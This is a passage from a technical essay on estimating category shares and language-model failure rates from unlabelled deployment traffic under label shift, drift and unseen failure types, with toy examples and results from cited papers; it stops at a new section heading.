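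They compared six methods on 42 datasets of tables, texts and images, with 2 to 100 categories. For each dataset they ranked the methods from 1, the most accurate, to 6. The new version had an average rank of 1.9, the earlier kernel density method 2.2, EM 2.5, adjusted count 4.1, counting 4.6 and averaging probabilities 5.7. The new version's lead was statistically significant over EM but not over the earlier version.

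The LeQua reviews are the closest of these datasets to language-model traffic. In the sentiment task, with traffic samples of 250 reviews, counting was off by an average of 9.3 percentage points, adjusted count by 3.1, EM by 2.4 and the new method by 2.3. In the task with 28 product categories and samples of 1,000 reviews, the average error per category was 1.4 points for counting and 1.2 for both EM and the new method. The average category share in that task is 3.6%, so even the best methods were off by about a third of that. None of the six methods uses transport.

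In the same comparison, bootstrap intervals around the counting estimate were narrow and often missed the true shares, because resampling doesn't remove the bias of counting. The fraction of true shares they contained differed from the intended 95% by an average of 39 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for intervals from a Bayesian version of adjusted count.

Moreo and colleagues also tested cases where many of the true shares were close to zero, as the shares of most failure types would be. The shares were harder to estimate in these cases, and the Bayesian methods did better with a prior that favoured shares near zero. A developer could base a similar prior on failure rates from earlier labelled traffic, but with little new data the estimate would mostly reflect those earlier rates.

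## What happens when the inputs within a category change

In most tests of quantification methods, researchers vary the category shares by subsampling each category at random. González and colleagues point out that this produces pure label shift, because a random subsample has the same distribution as the category it comes from. They warn that in practice it is hard to ensure or verify that the distribution within each category stays the same. For example, when Twitter raised its length limit from 140 to 280 characters in 2017, both positive and negative tweets could become longer.

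*Drift* is a change of this kind in a category distribution. Chatbot traffic can drift for many reasons. Programmers might paste in whole files instead of short snippets, or a new version of the model might phrase all its answers differently. An estimator's accuracy under pure label shift is little evidence of its accuracy under drift.

### How much drift transport tolerates

Suppose embeddings are points on a line. Every evaluation text in the first category lies at 0, every one in the second lies at 10, and 80% of the traffic belongs to the first category. If all the traffic then moves by 3, 80% of it lies at 3 and 20% at 13.

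If h is the trial weight of the first category, then at h = 0.8 every unit of mass moves a distance of 3, which costs 9 with squared distances. If h is lower, some of the traffic at 3 has to get its mass from 10, at a cost of 49 per unit. If h is higher, some of the traffic at 13 has to get its mass from 0, at a cost of 169. The transport cost is therefore

W(h) = 9 + 40 × (0.8 − h) when h is below 0.8

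W(h) = 9 + 160 × (h − 0.8) when h is above 0.8.

The minimum is still at 80%, so the drift raises the cost without changing the estimate.

If the traffic moves by 6 instead, the first category's texts lie at 6, which is closer to 10 than to 0. Weighting by the true shares gives a transport cost of 36. Putting all the weight on the second category lowers the cost to 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 36 = 20, so the estimate falls from 80% to 0%. A drift of 6 in the opposite direction would raise it to 100%.

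The turning point is half the gap between the categories. If the gap is g and a text drifts by δ towards the other category, its own category can supply it at a cost of δ² and the other category at a cost of (g − δ)². Its own category is cheaper when

δ² < (g − δ)², which means δ < g/2.

In more than one dimension, only the part of the drift that points towards the other category matters, because sideways drift adds the same amount to both transport costs. With several categories, the condition applies to every pair, so a drift shorter than half the distance to the nearest other category is always harmless.

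This rule is exact only when each category sits at a single point. Suppose instead that the first category is spread evenly from −5 to 5 and the second from 5 to 15. The centres are still 10 apart and the categories don't overlap, but even with unlimited data, a drift of 1 lowers the estimate from 80% to 74%, and a drift of 3 lowers it to 56%. The drift moves some of the first category's texts past 5, where only the second category has evaluation items, and giving that category more weight matches these texts with the least transport.

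Overlap between the categories makes the problem worse. In the two-sign example, suppose 10% of the traffic still fails but non-failures now show 0 with probability 0.35 instead of 0.3. Then 39.5% of the traffic shows 0, and the estimated failure rate is (0.395 − 0.3)/0.5 = 19%. If failures showed 0 with probability 0.35, so that the gap between the categories was only 0.05, the same drift would raise the estimate to 100%. Embeddings of failed and sound responses probably overlap a lot, so a developer should treat half the gap as a rough upper limit for the drift. The developer can measure the gap on the evaluation set, but measuring the drift requires knowing which traffic texts belong to which category.

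Freulon and colleagues used optimal transport on blood samples partly to tolerate some drift. They do not assume that a cell type has the same distribution in two samples, because staining and instrument settings differ between laboratories. In a simulation with ten cell types and ten markers, they distorted the unlabelled sample with a non-linear function. Over 100 pairs of samples, they found that their method, CytOpT, had a better combination of accuracy and stability than three methods that sort cells into groups and then count them. The simulation covers only one distortion, and they give no bound on how much drift the estimator can tolerate.

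### Why failures look different when users ask different questions

Label shift is a safer assumption when the categories are kinds of request than when they are outcomes, because whether a response fails often depends on the question. When the mix of questions changes, the error in the estimated failure rate can be large.

For example, suppose a chatbot invents a citation in 20% of its answers to legal questions and in 2% of its other answers. Legal questions make up half of the evaluation set and 80% of the traffic.

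| | Evaluation set | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 11% | 16.4% |
| Legal questions among failures | 91% | 98% |
| Legal questions among sound answers | 45% | 77% |

Both category distributions have changed. If the embedding shows only whether a question is legal, the estimator looks for the failure share h that solves

0.909h + 0.449(1 − h) = 0.80.

The solution is 76%, more than four times the true rate. Users have just asked more legal questions, but the estimator can account for them only by adding failures. If legal questions had instead fallen to 10% of the traffic, the estimate would be 0% and the true rate 3.8%.

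Covariate shift does hold here, so applying the evaluation set's failure rate for each topic to the traffic gives the correct answer, 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%. Nearest-neighbour matching would give the same result, as would the input design with legal and other questions as its categories. Splitting the outcome categories by topic would again restore label shift, but the developer would also need a feature that depends on the response, because an embedding that captures only the topic can't distinguish a legal failure from a sound legal answer.

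However, *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) warns that covariate shift may no longer hold once an embedding leaves out detail. Suppose that half of the legal questions in the evaluation set concern case law, with a failure rate of 38%, and half concern contracts, with a failure rate of 2%. If all the legal questions in the traffic are about contracts, the true failure rate is 2%, but an embedding that merges the two kinds still gives an estimate of 16.4%. Label shift, by contrast, holds under any embedding if it holds for the full texts.

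Sometimes neither assumption holds. Lipton and colleagues give the example of an unobserved variable that affects both the features and the category. A user's experience could be such a variable if beginners write vaguer coding requests and also get more broken code for reasons the embedding doesn't capture.

### One traffic sample, two failure rates

In the original two-sign example, 35% of the traffic shows 0. If the categories haven't changed, this means that 10% of the responses fail. But the probabilities of showing 0 may have dropped from 0.8 to 0.5 for failures and from 0.3 to 0.2 for non-failures. In that case half of the responses fail:

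0.10 × 0.8 + 0.90 × 0.3 = 0.35

0.50 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.2 = 0.35.

The estimator returns 10% in both cases. Collecting more traffic would only measure the 35% more precisely.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this limit. Even someone who knows the labelled distribution and the distribution of the unlabelled inputs exactly can't determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the unlabelled data, unless further assumptions fix the chance of each label for each input. No single method therefore works for every kind of shift. In their example, each of two categories follows a bell curve, and the mix of the two curves changes. The same data fit both label shift and covariate shift, but the two assumptions imply different error rates for every classifier.

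The limit also matters when a developer monitors traffic to detect changes in the failure rate. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) shows that if the distribution of inputs within each category is fixed, any change in the overall distribution must come from a change in the categories' shares. Without that condition, the developer can't conclude from a change in traffic that the failure rate has changed. The failure rate can also change while the traffic stays the same, for instance because the company adopts a stricter definition of failure.

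### What the leftover transport cost can reveal

The estimator also returns the *leftover cost*, the transport cost that remains at the estimated shares. With unlimited data and no smoothing, the leftover cost is zero under label shift, so a positive value means that the inputs within some category have changed or that the traffic contains a new category.

Lipton and colleagues propose a similar check for their own estimator. They reweight the labelled data with the estimated shares and use a kernel two-sample test to compare the result with the unlabelled data. A test of this kind can refute label shift but can't confirm it. This is compatible with what *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) states, that nobody can verify label shift or covariate shift without labels from the target. In the two-sign example, the leftover cost is zero whenever between 30% and 80% of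 the traffic shows 0, so both explanations of the 35% pass the test. If 28% of the traffic showed 0, for example, the leftover cost would be 0.02.

A richer embedding detects more kinds of drift, but many of them may be harmless. Suppose 40% of failures and 40% of non-failures in the evaluation set contain a web link. If 55% of deployment traffic contains one, no weighting of failures and non-failures can match that share, so the transport cost stays above zero even after reweighting. The estimated failure rate may still be right if links are unrelated to failure.

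The size of the leftover cost doesn't reliably indicate the size of the error either. With the two tight categories at 0 and 10, a drift of 4 leaves a cost of 4² = 16 and a correct estimate of 80%. A drift of 8 moves the traffic to 8 and 18, so the second category receives all the weight. The cost is again 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 64 = 16, but the estimate is 0%.

Chance differences between samples also add to the measured transport distance. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, drew pairs of samples from the same normal distribution, so the true transport distance was zero. The measured distance was large in high dimensions, and much larger samples reduced it only slightly. In d dimensions this error shrinks at the rate N^(−1/d), where N is the sample size. At that rate, halving the error in 70 dimensions would take 2^70 times as much data.

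Chen and Xia correct for this by splitting each sample in half. They measure the distance between the two halves of the same sample, which is due to chance alone, and use it to adjust the distance between the samples. (The Sinkhorn divergence would not help with exact transport, because the cost of matching a sample to itself is then zero.)

A developer can find out how much leftover cost to expect without drift by making mock traffic from the evaluation set:

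1. Set aside half of the evaluation items in each category.
2. Draw mock traffic from them, using the shares estimated for the real traffic.
3. Run the estimator on the mock traffic with the other half as the evaluation set, and record the leftover cost.
4. Repeat with different splits, then run the estimator on equally large samples of real traffic.

If the real traffic consistently has a higher leftover cost than the mock traffic, the developer has evidence against label shift. Similar costs mean only that the developer couldn't detect drift with this embedding and sample size.

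### Tests on cells and photographs

*Disentangling Marginal Capacity from Geometry in Optimal-Transport Label Transfer* compares several estimators of category shares on data with drift. In the first test, the labelled cells were separated from their tissue and then put through RNA sequencing. The unlabelled cells came from the same tissue but were measured in place with another technique. The change of technique alters how each of the seven cell types looks in the data. The second test used Office-Home, which has 15,588 images of 65 kinds of object in four visual styles.

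The researchers used each estimate as the category weights in a transport plan and gave every unlabelled item the category that sent it the most mass. They calculated micro recall, the fraction of all items that received the correct label. In the table, "gap closed" is the improvement over using the labelled set's own shares, as a percentage of the improvement from using the true shares. RLLS is a regularised version of BBSE.

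| Shares used as weights | Cells labelled correctly | Gap closed | Images labelled correctly | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled set's own | 39.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Equal for all categories | 55.7% | 51% | 44.8% | 6% |
| BBSE | 45.1% | 17.8% | 48.6% | 29% |
| RLLS | 45.1% | 17.8% | 49.0% | 31% |
| EM | 40.9% | 4.7% | 51.0% | 43% |
| JCPOT | 59.5% | 62% | 53.7% | 59% |
| Nearest neighbours | 61.6% | 69% | 51.8% | 48% |
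| True shares | 71.8% | 100% | 60.6% | 100% |

On the cell data, BBSE, RLLS and EM did worse than assuming equal shares for all seven cell types. The researchers attribute this to the change of technique, which violates the label shift assumption. That can't be the whole explanation, because the theoretical justification for JCPOT relies on the same assumption. The difference may be that transport can tolerate moderate drift, as it does in the example with two tight categories.

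These figures measure correct labels, but the error in the estimated shares matters more for a failure rate, and JCPOT's results there are mixed. The researchers measured this error with the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the estimated and true shares, which is zero for a perfect estimate. On the images, JCPOT had the lowest divergence, 0.252, just below the 0.257 for nearest neighbours. The labelled set's own shares had a divergence of 0.481.

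On the cell data, the labelled set's own shares had a divergence of 1.013 from the true shares, compared with 0.585 for nearest neighbours and 0.602 for equal shares. JCPOT and EM don't appear in that comparison because it omits estimates further from the truth than the labelled set's own shares. By this measure, JCPOT's estimate was worse than making no correction, even though it greatly improved the labels. The researchers explain that giving a rare category too much weight does little harm to the labels. However, the same error would count in full when estimating a failure rate.

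The ranking also changed on a public tumour-cell dataset with two samples. With the labelled set's own shares, transport labelled 22.4% of the cells correctly in the first sample and 47.7% in the second. JCPOT reduced these figures to 15.7% and 38.9%, and nearest neighbours reduced them to 16.7% and 43.7%. BBSE raised the first figure to 31.6%, about the same as with the true shares, but lowered the second to 43.6%. However, JCPOT and nearest neighbours improved the average recall per cell type, which weights rare and common types equally.

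Before computing distances, the researchers subtracted each sample's average position from its embeddings. This removes any drift that all categories share, but the average also depends on the category shares, so subtracting it can distort the estimate of those shares. Suppose failures lie at 0 and non-failures at 10, and there is no drift. The evaluation set contains 60% failures and the traffic 1%, so their averages are 4 and 9.9. After the subtraction, evaluation failures lie at −4, evaluation non-failures at 6, and the traffic's non-failures at 0.1. The traffic's non-failures are now closer to the evaluation failures than to the evaluation non-failures, so the estimated failure rate is 100% instead of 1%. With two tight categories, the subtraction is safe only if the failure share differs by less than 50 percentage points between the samples.

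### Estimating shares and drift together

A developer could instead estimate the drift along with the category shares. In the example with tight categories at 0 and 10, suppose all the traffic has moved by the same unknown distance. Only the true shares and distance then make the transport cost zero. The two-sign example has no unique solution, since 10% and 50% both fit perfectly. A joint model therefore has to restrict how the categories can drift.

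Rakotomamonjy, Flamary and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Transport for Conditional Domain Matching and Label Shift*, address *generalised target shift*, in which both the shares and the category distributions change. Their estimator has three steps:

1. Divide the unlabelled data into as many clusters as there are categories, and record each cluster's share.
2. Measure the distance from every cluster to every labelled category.
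3. Pair clusters and categories one to one so that the total distance is as small as possible. Each category gets the share of its cluster.

One-to-one matching can tolerate more drift than reweighting does. When the tight categories drift by 6, the clusters move from 0 and 10 to 6 and 16. The correct pairing has a total distance of 6 + 6 = 12 and the reverse pairing has 4 + 16 = 20, so the method chooses the correct pairing and the estimate stays at 80%, whereas reweighting gives 0%. The second category is nearer to both clusters, but the one-to-one rule prevents it from being matched to both.

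Rakotomamonjy and colleagues prove that the pairing is correct if no other pairing has a smaller total distance. This condition holds if each category, after drifting, is still closer to its own labelled items than to any other category's. They acknowledge that they can't check this without labels for the target data. In 12 of 16 experiments, their estimated shares were more accurate than those of a competing method whose estimator assumes label shift. Their complete method, which also trains the embedding, did not beat its competitors on one pair of digit datasets, possibly because the drift there violated the condition.

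For language models, the clusters are the main difficulty. Texts tend to cluster by topic, and failures that make up 1% of the traffic are unlikely to form their own cluster. Rakotomamonjy and colleagues expect one version of their method to give poor estimates when the data have many dimensions or the shares are very unequal.

*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses another model of the drift, which includes label shift and covariate shift as special cases. Each item's weight is the product of a factor for its input and a factor for its category. In the two-sign example, label shift gives a failure rate of 10% and covariate shift gives 40%. The model allows both, so the traffic alone isn't enough to determine which rate is correct.

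*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) uses a narrower model, in which the same function of the input changes every category's distribution. This rules out the explanation with 50% failures, which would need a different function for each of the two categories. The shares are then identifiable if the function belongs to a suitably restricted class, the category distributions are linearly independent, and every category occurs in the traffic.

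*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lets the category shares change together with some of the features, and assumes that the other features keep the same distribution given the category and those features. As before, the proof that the data determine the shift requires a form of linear independence. The assumption could suit named features such as the language or length of a prompt. It suits embeddings less well, because a change in language or length can affect many coordinates at once.

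Chen and Xia bound the error caused by both covariate shift and concept shift. They measure covariate shift by the transport cost between the source and target inputs. For concept shift, they use the transport plan to pair source and target items, then average the difference between the paired items' labels. The target error is at most the source error plus a constant times each measure. In a test on enzymes, they used 60 families as the source and predicted the error on 120 others. The bound followed the actual error closely, and the measure of concept shift accounted for much of the difficulty.

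The measure of concept shift needs labels from the target, so a developer can't compute it from unlabelled traffic. It also overestimates the change when failures are partly random. If every prompt had a 30% chance of failure in both samples, 42% of the pairs (2 × 0.3 × 0.7) would have different labels, even though nothing had changed.

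## What happens when a failure type is missing from the evaluation set

An evaluation set covers only the categories its developer thought of. Users send requests that nobody foresaw, and developers sometimes discover a kind of misbehaviour only in real traffic. An *absent category* is one that occurs in deployment but has no examples in the evaluation set. In the outcome design it could be a new type of failure, and in the input design a new kind of request. If u is the share of absent categories and Q_new their distribution, the traffic is

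π_1Q_1 + … + π_KQ_K + uQ_new, with π_1 + … + π_K + u = 1.

Researchers call this *open-set label shift* when the known distributions Q_1 to Q_K are the same in both samples. The transport estimator requires the weights h_k of the known categories to add up to one. This forces u to be zero, so the estimator counts the new type under known categories.

Suppose again that embeddings are points on a line, with one category of evaluation texts at 0 and the other at 10. In the traffic, 60% of the texts lie at 0, 35% at 10, and 5% belong to a new type at 14. The transport cost per unit of mass is the squared distance, which is 4² = 16 from the new type to the second category and 14² = 196 to the first. The estimator therefore counts the whole new type as the second category and returns 60% and 40%. The only sign of the new type is a remaining transport cost of 0.05 × 16 = 0.8.

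When categories overlap, a new type can change the estimate by more than its own share of the traffic. In the two-sign example, suppose 10% of the traffic is known failures, 85% is non-failures and 5% is a new type that always shows 0. Then 38.5% of the traffic shows 0, and the estimated failure share is (0.385 − 0.3)/0.5 = 17%. If the new type always shows 1, the estimate is 7%, which is less than the share of known failures alone. The leftover transport cost is zero in both cases. If known failures showed 0 with probability 0.35 instead of 0.8, a new type that always shows 0 would raise the estimate to 80%.

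### Leaving some traffic unmatched

One remedy is *partial transport*, which matches only some of the mass. The developer lets the weights h_k add up to less than one and sets a price τ for each unit of traffic left unmatched. The estimator then minimises

transport cost of the matched traffic + τ × unmatched share.

In the example on the line, a penalty of 9 for leaving text unmatched gives the right answer. Matching the new type would add a penalty of 16, so leaving it unmatched gives a lower total. The estimates are then 60% and 35%, with 5% unmatched. The penalty works like an extra category that is equally far from every text. In another version, the developer fixes the unmatched share in advance, but that requires knowing u.

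*Unbalanced transport* replaces the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. A common form penalizes any difference between the matched and the actual traffic, with strength λ. If the category weights are free, a text whose nearest known category is at cost C keeps exp(−C/λ) of its mass. With λ = 9, the new type keeps 17% of its mass, so the second category gets 35.8% of the traffic and 4.2% stays unmatched.

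Kechaou, Herault and colleagues (2020), in *Open Set Domain Adaptation using Optimal Transport*, reject new items before estimating the shares. Their method has three steps:

1. Keep the weights of the evaluation items fixed and let the weights of the traffic items vary. Each evaluation item then sends most of its mass to the traffic items closest to it.
2. Reject the traffic items that receive less mass than a threshold.
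3. Estimate the category shares from the remaining traffic by the same kind of reweighting as in JCPOT.

The threshold applies to the mass an item receives, not to its distance. An item of the new type at 14 receives little because the evaluation items at 10 send most of their mass to closer traffic. The smoothing strength ε affects which items look new. Without smoothing, each evaluation item sends all its mass to the nearest traffic item, so 1,000 evaluation items could reach at most 1,000 of 10,000 traffic items, and the other 9,000 would look new. A known category that has grown a lot is also at risk of looking new, because its evaluation items divide a small mass among many traffic items.

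Kechaou and colleagues tested the method on images of digits, with some digits missing from the labelled set. They measured the F1 score, which combines the fraction of detections that are correct with the fraction of items found and equals 1 for a perfect result. The full method scored 0.82 to 0.97 when both samples came from the same collection of images, but only 0.52 to 0.82 when they came from different collections, so that the digits also looked different. In separate tests of the rejection step on these images, the missing digits made up 40% to 60% of the unlabelled images, far more than a developer would expect of a new failure type. Kechaou and colleagues did not report the errors in the estimated shares.

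### Telling a new type from drift

A rejection threshold low enough to catch new types can also reject known ones that have drifted. In the example on the line, suppose all the traffic moves by 4, to 4, 14 and 18. The shift is less than half the gap between the known categories, so ordinary transport would still match both of them correctly. But every known text is now at a squared distance of 16 from its category in the evaluation set, and the new type is at 64 from the nearest category. With a threshold of 9, partial transport leaves all the traffic unmatched, so the estimated share of new traffic is 100%.

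A penalty of 25 for unmatched mass would give the right shares for the drifted traffic. Without drift, the method would count the new type as known at that penalty, because 16 is less than 25. Choosing the right penalty therefore requires knowing how far the known categories have drifted.

Unbalanced transport has the same problem in a milder form. With λ = 9 and a drift of 4, it leaves 84% of the traffic unmatched, so its estimate of the new category's share is wrong. The ratio between the two known categories is still correct, at 63 to 37, because both lose the same fraction of their mass.

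The rule based on received mass handles some drifts better. After a drift of 4 to the right, evaluation items at 10 send their mass to the traffic at 14, so the method correctly rejects only the traffic at 18. After a drift of 4 to the left, the traffic lies at −4, 6 and 10. Evaluation items at 10 then send their mass to the new type, which is also at 10, and the method wrongly rejects the known texts at 6. The estimated shares are 92% and 8%, while the correct shares among known texts are 63% and 37%.

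The threshold can't be too low, because some texts of known types will exceed it just by happening to lie far from any evaluation item. If 5% do, about 5% of the traffic will seem new even when none of it is. A developer can measure this rate on mock traffic made from evaluation items. The developer can also remove each known category from the evaluation set in turn and check whether the method finds it in the mock traffic. This shows which new types the method could detect, though a real one may be harder to detect if it resembles the known categories more closely than they resemble each other.

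### When the traffic determines the new share

Even with no drift and unlimited data, the new category's share of the traffic may be impossible to determine. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* that a larger share always fits the traffic equally well, because one can reduce all the known shares by the same factor and assign the removed texts to the new category.

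In the example on the line, shares of 48%, 28% and 24% fit the traffic as well as 60%, 35% and 5% do. With the first set of shares, the new category would have 50% of its texts at 0, 29% at 10 and 21% at 14. Nothing in the traffic rules this out, because nobody has seen a labelled example of the new category.

The traffic does give a lower bound. The known categories can't account for more texts of any kind than the traffic contains, so the developer can look for the largest total h_1 + … + h_K for which

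h_1Q_1 + … + h_KQ_K ≤ traffic

holds for every kind of text. The new share is at least one minus this total. The bound is 5% in the example on the line, because no known category produces texts at 14. In the two-sign example it is 0%, although the true new share is 5%, because known failures and non-failures can account for all the traffic.

Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, determine when the data fix the new share exactly. They assume label shift among the known categories and prove results for three conditions:

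- *Weak positivity* means that there are some kinds of text that the new category never produces, and that the known categories are linearly independent on those texts alone. This is necessary if every category, including the new one, has a share above zero.
- *Strong positivity* means that each known category also has some kind of text that no other category produces, known or new. This is sufficient.
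- *Separability* means that the new category has no texts in common with any known one, and that the known categories are linearly independent. This is also sufficient.

Weak positivity isn't enough because the developer doesn't know which texts the new category avoids. Garg and colleagues give an example with five kinds of text, here labelled A to E, and two known categories. The last two columns show two possible new categories.

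| Kind of text | Known category 1 | Known category 2 | Traffic | New category, solution 1 | New category, solution 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 56% | 35.6% | 17.0% | 0% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 20.7% | 6.8% | 0% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 9.0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| D | 10% | 4% | 4.2% | 0% | 1.0% |
| E | 0% | 0% | 30.5% | 76.2% | 98.4% |

In the first solution, the two known categories have shares of 30% each and the new one has 40%. In the second, the known categories have 19% and 50%, and the new one has 31%. Both solutions reproduce the traffic exactly and satisfy weak positivity, the first on texts C and D and the second on A and B. The lower bound on the new category's share is 31%, but its true share could be 40%.

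Under strong positivity, the developer can calculate each known type's share of the traffic from a ratio. Suppose 30% of coding requests contain a stack trace, nothing else in the traffic does, and 12% of the traffic contains one. Then coding requests make up 12/30 = 40% of the traffic. If the new type sometimes contains stack traces too, this ratio overestimates the share of coding requests and leaves too small a share for the new type. The traffic therefore gives only a lower bound on the new type's share when strong positivity fails.

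No one can verify these conditions from unlabelled traffic, because they concern which texts a category produces, and that category has no labelled examples. They also depend on how much detail the embedding keeps.

### Estimating the new share with PULSE

Real texts rarely repeat, so a developer can't calculate the ratio for each text separately. Garg and colleagues apply the idea to classifier scores in a method called PULSE:

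1. Train a classifier on the known categories.
2. For each category, compare how often held-out evaluation items and traffic items receive very high scores for it. The ratio estimates the category's share of the traffic.
3. Rescale these shares to add up to one, and resample the evaluation set with them.
4. Train a second classifier to separate the resampled evaluation set from the traffic. Use its scores in the same way to estimate what fraction of the traffic is known. The rest is new.

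Step 3 includes rescaling because the separate estimates in step 2 tend to be too high. Their errors add up over many categories, so subtracting their sum from one would leave too little for the new category.

In tests on seven datasets, PULSE's average error in estimating the new category's share ranged from 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. On newsgroup posts, the only text dataset, the error was 6.1 points, compared with 37.3 for estimating each known category's share separately and subtracting the total from 100%. On one image dataset, a simpler classifier that ignores label shift among the known categories had an error of 4.6 points, compared with 7.8 for PULSE.

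The new categories in the main tests made up 22% to 64% of the unlabelled data. The error was larger than 5 points on five of the seven datasets, and the entire new share in the example on the line was only 5%. Errors may be smaller when the new share is small, but these results don't show that PULSE could distinguish a 5% share from none.

Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025) prove in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* that strong positivity is no longer enough for the guarantees to hold if the distributions of the known categories can change. For any algorithm, there is a case that satisfies strong positivity and has a perfect classifier, but in which the algorithm is wrong at least half the time on average.

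Their own method, CoLOR, makes two other assumptions: the new category is separable from the known ones, and known categories in the traffic contain only kinds of text that also occur in the evaluation set. The frequencies of these kinds can change freely, as when Python questions become more common among coding requests. But a drift of 4 in the example on the line would violate the second assumption, because it moves known texts to places where the evaluation set has none. CoLOR avoids the threshold conflict by assuming that such drift doesn't happen.

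Chaudhari and colleagues tested CoLOR on images and Amazon reviews and found that it detected new categories significantly better than earlier methods when the known categories had changed. Its advantage was greatest when the new category was a small part of the traffic, which is the most likely situation for a new failure type.

### Assuming a form for the new category

Separability is a strong assumption for language-model failures, since a new failure may look much like a sound answer. Liu and colleagues allow the new category to overlap with the known ones but restrict the shape of its distribution. In their *density ratio model*, every category is a reweighted version of the first:

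Q_k(x) = Q_1(x) × exp(s_k + t_k · φ(x)).

Here φ(x) is a list of features of text x, such as its embedding, and the numbers s_k and t_k are estimated from the data. The distribution Q_1 can have any shape. The same formula applies to the new category, with its own s and t.

This restriction rules out the alternative explanations in which the new category has a larger share. In those explanations, the new category is partly a blend of the known ones, and a blend of several exponential curves is generally not an exponential curve. The restriction doesn't help in the two-sign example, because the formula there can produce any distribution that gives both signs a positive probability.

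Liu and colleagues fit the model by maximum likelihood and derive confidence intervals for all the shares, which they believe are the first valid intervals for open-set label shift. They ran 1,000 simulations with six features, 1,200 labelled items, 1,200 unlabelled items, three known categories and a new category with a share of 40%. The typical error in estimating that share was 4.0 percentage points, compared with about 10 for PULSE, and the 95% intervals contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time. The simulated data followed the density ratio model exactly, and the categories overlapped everywhere, which violates PULSE's assumptions.

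They also used data on mobile phones with 20 features, treating the most expensive of four price classes as new.

| Price class | True share | Density ratio model | 95% interval | PULSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 20.7% | 18.5–23.0% | 11.2% |
| Second | 20% | 18.8% | 16.6–21.0% | 13.3% |
| Third | 20% | 19.1% | 17.0–21.4% | 36.8% |
| Highest (new) | 40% | 41.4% | 38.7–44.2% | 38.8% |

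The model was much more accurate for the known classes, but PULSE came slightly closer for the new one.

The theory requires the new category's share to be above zero, so the intervals aren't designed to test whether a new category exists. With an embedding of 768 numbers, the new category alone would have 769 unknown parameters, which a developer would have to estimate without any labelled examples. Liu and colleagues leave data with many features to future work.

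### Using stand-ins for the new category

A developer can also collect examples meant to resemble whatever is missing. *Open Set Label Shift with Test Time Out-of-Distribution Reference* (Ye, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2025) combines a classifier for the known categories with a detector that separates known items from new ones. The method estimates the share of each known category and of new items by maximum likelihood, then corrects the share of new items for the detector's errors.

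The correction can work like adjusted count. Suppose the detector flags 80% of the stand-ins, 5% of the evaluation items and 8.75% of the traffic. The estimated new share is then

(8.75 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 5%.

This estimate is right only if the detector flags the real new type as often as the stand-ins. If the real type looks more like known responses and the detector flags only 40% of it, a true share of 5% leads to an estimate of 2.3%. The 5% false alarm rate must also hold for the mix of known categories in the traffic. If the detector flags adversarial prompts more often than coding requests, a change in their shares will look like a change in the new type's share.

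For a language model, the stand-ins could be failures of other models or responses people have written to imitate failures they fear. These examples add information that the traffic lacks, but only about the kinds of failure somebody has imagined.

### Protecting the known shares

A developer may only want to keep a new failure type from distorting the estimates for the known types. This goal is called *robustness*, and it can be achieved even when the new type's share cannot be measured.

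*Estimation of proportions under Open set Label Shift using Mahalanobis Projection* (Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2024) changes kernel matching so that the weights of the known categories can add up to less than one. With a bell-curve similarity, texts far from every known category barely affect the weights because they have almost no similarity to any of them. In the example on the line, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 gives estimates of 60% and 35.7%, leaving 4.3% for the new type.

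The test used simulated data with five known categories, and the table shows the results in ten dimensions. The error is the square root of the summed squared errors in the known shares. The third method also accounts for how much the features vary within each category.

| Method | No new category | 20% new, far away | 20% new, close |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBSE | 0.010 | 0.217 | 0.124 |
| Kernel matching | 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.122 |
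| Kernel matching, adjusted for variation | 0.007 | 0.020 | 0.109 |

Kernel matching was robust to a new category that was distant from the known ones, but not to a close one. BBSE was not robust in either case, because it relies on classifier scores that add up to one for every text, so even a text unlike anything in the evaluation set counts fully towards the known categories.

The width of the bell curve acts like a rejection threshold. If all the traffic on the line drifts by 4, the same bell curve gives a new share of 86%.

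Maximum likelihood has a guarantee that holds for any kind of new category, near or far. Lecestre keeps the weights adding up to one and aims to recover the shares among known texts only, π_k/(1 − u). With probability at least 1 − exp(−ξ), the sum E of the absolute errors in these shares satisfies

C × E² ≤ u + (K log(m/K) + ξ)/m.

The constant C depends on how different the known categories are. This version of the result assumes that their distributions are known exactly. With three categories, 10,000 traffic texts and 95% confidence, the second term on the right is about 0.27%. Increasing the new share from zero to 0.1% therefore raises the bound on E only from 0.052/√C to 0.061/√C. At 5%, the bound is 0.23/√C, which allows large errors even if C is close to one.

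The guarantee doesn't cover transport, and it doesn't give the size of u. Robustness alone therefore can't provide a complete estimate, because the developer has to multiply the known shares by 1 − u to turn them into shares of all traffic.

### Finding out what is new

Even with an exact value of u, the developer would not know what the new texts are or how much harm they do. The 5% at 14 might be poems in a language missing from the evaluation set, or instructions for a new kind of fraud. The new share may also combine several types. In their tests, Garg and colleagues merged all the missing classes into a single new category, and the estimate doesn't separate them. Clustering the unmatched texts could suggest a division, but somebody would still have to read each cluster to identify the type of failure and judge its severity.

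For the same reason, none of these methods gives the new category's failure rate, which is needed to include it in the total.

The unmatched texts are a sensible place to start reading, and a small random sample is enough to find the common types among them. If a serious failure makes up a tenth of the unmatched texts, a sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one example. If it makes up a hundredth, the chance is only 39%. A new failure that resembles a known category won't be among the unmatched texts, so people also need to read some of the matched traffic.

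## From category shares to a failure rate

When the categories are kinds of input, the estimated failure rate depends on the shares π̂_k and on the failure rates r_k from the evaluation set, and either can be wrong.

### Two sources of error

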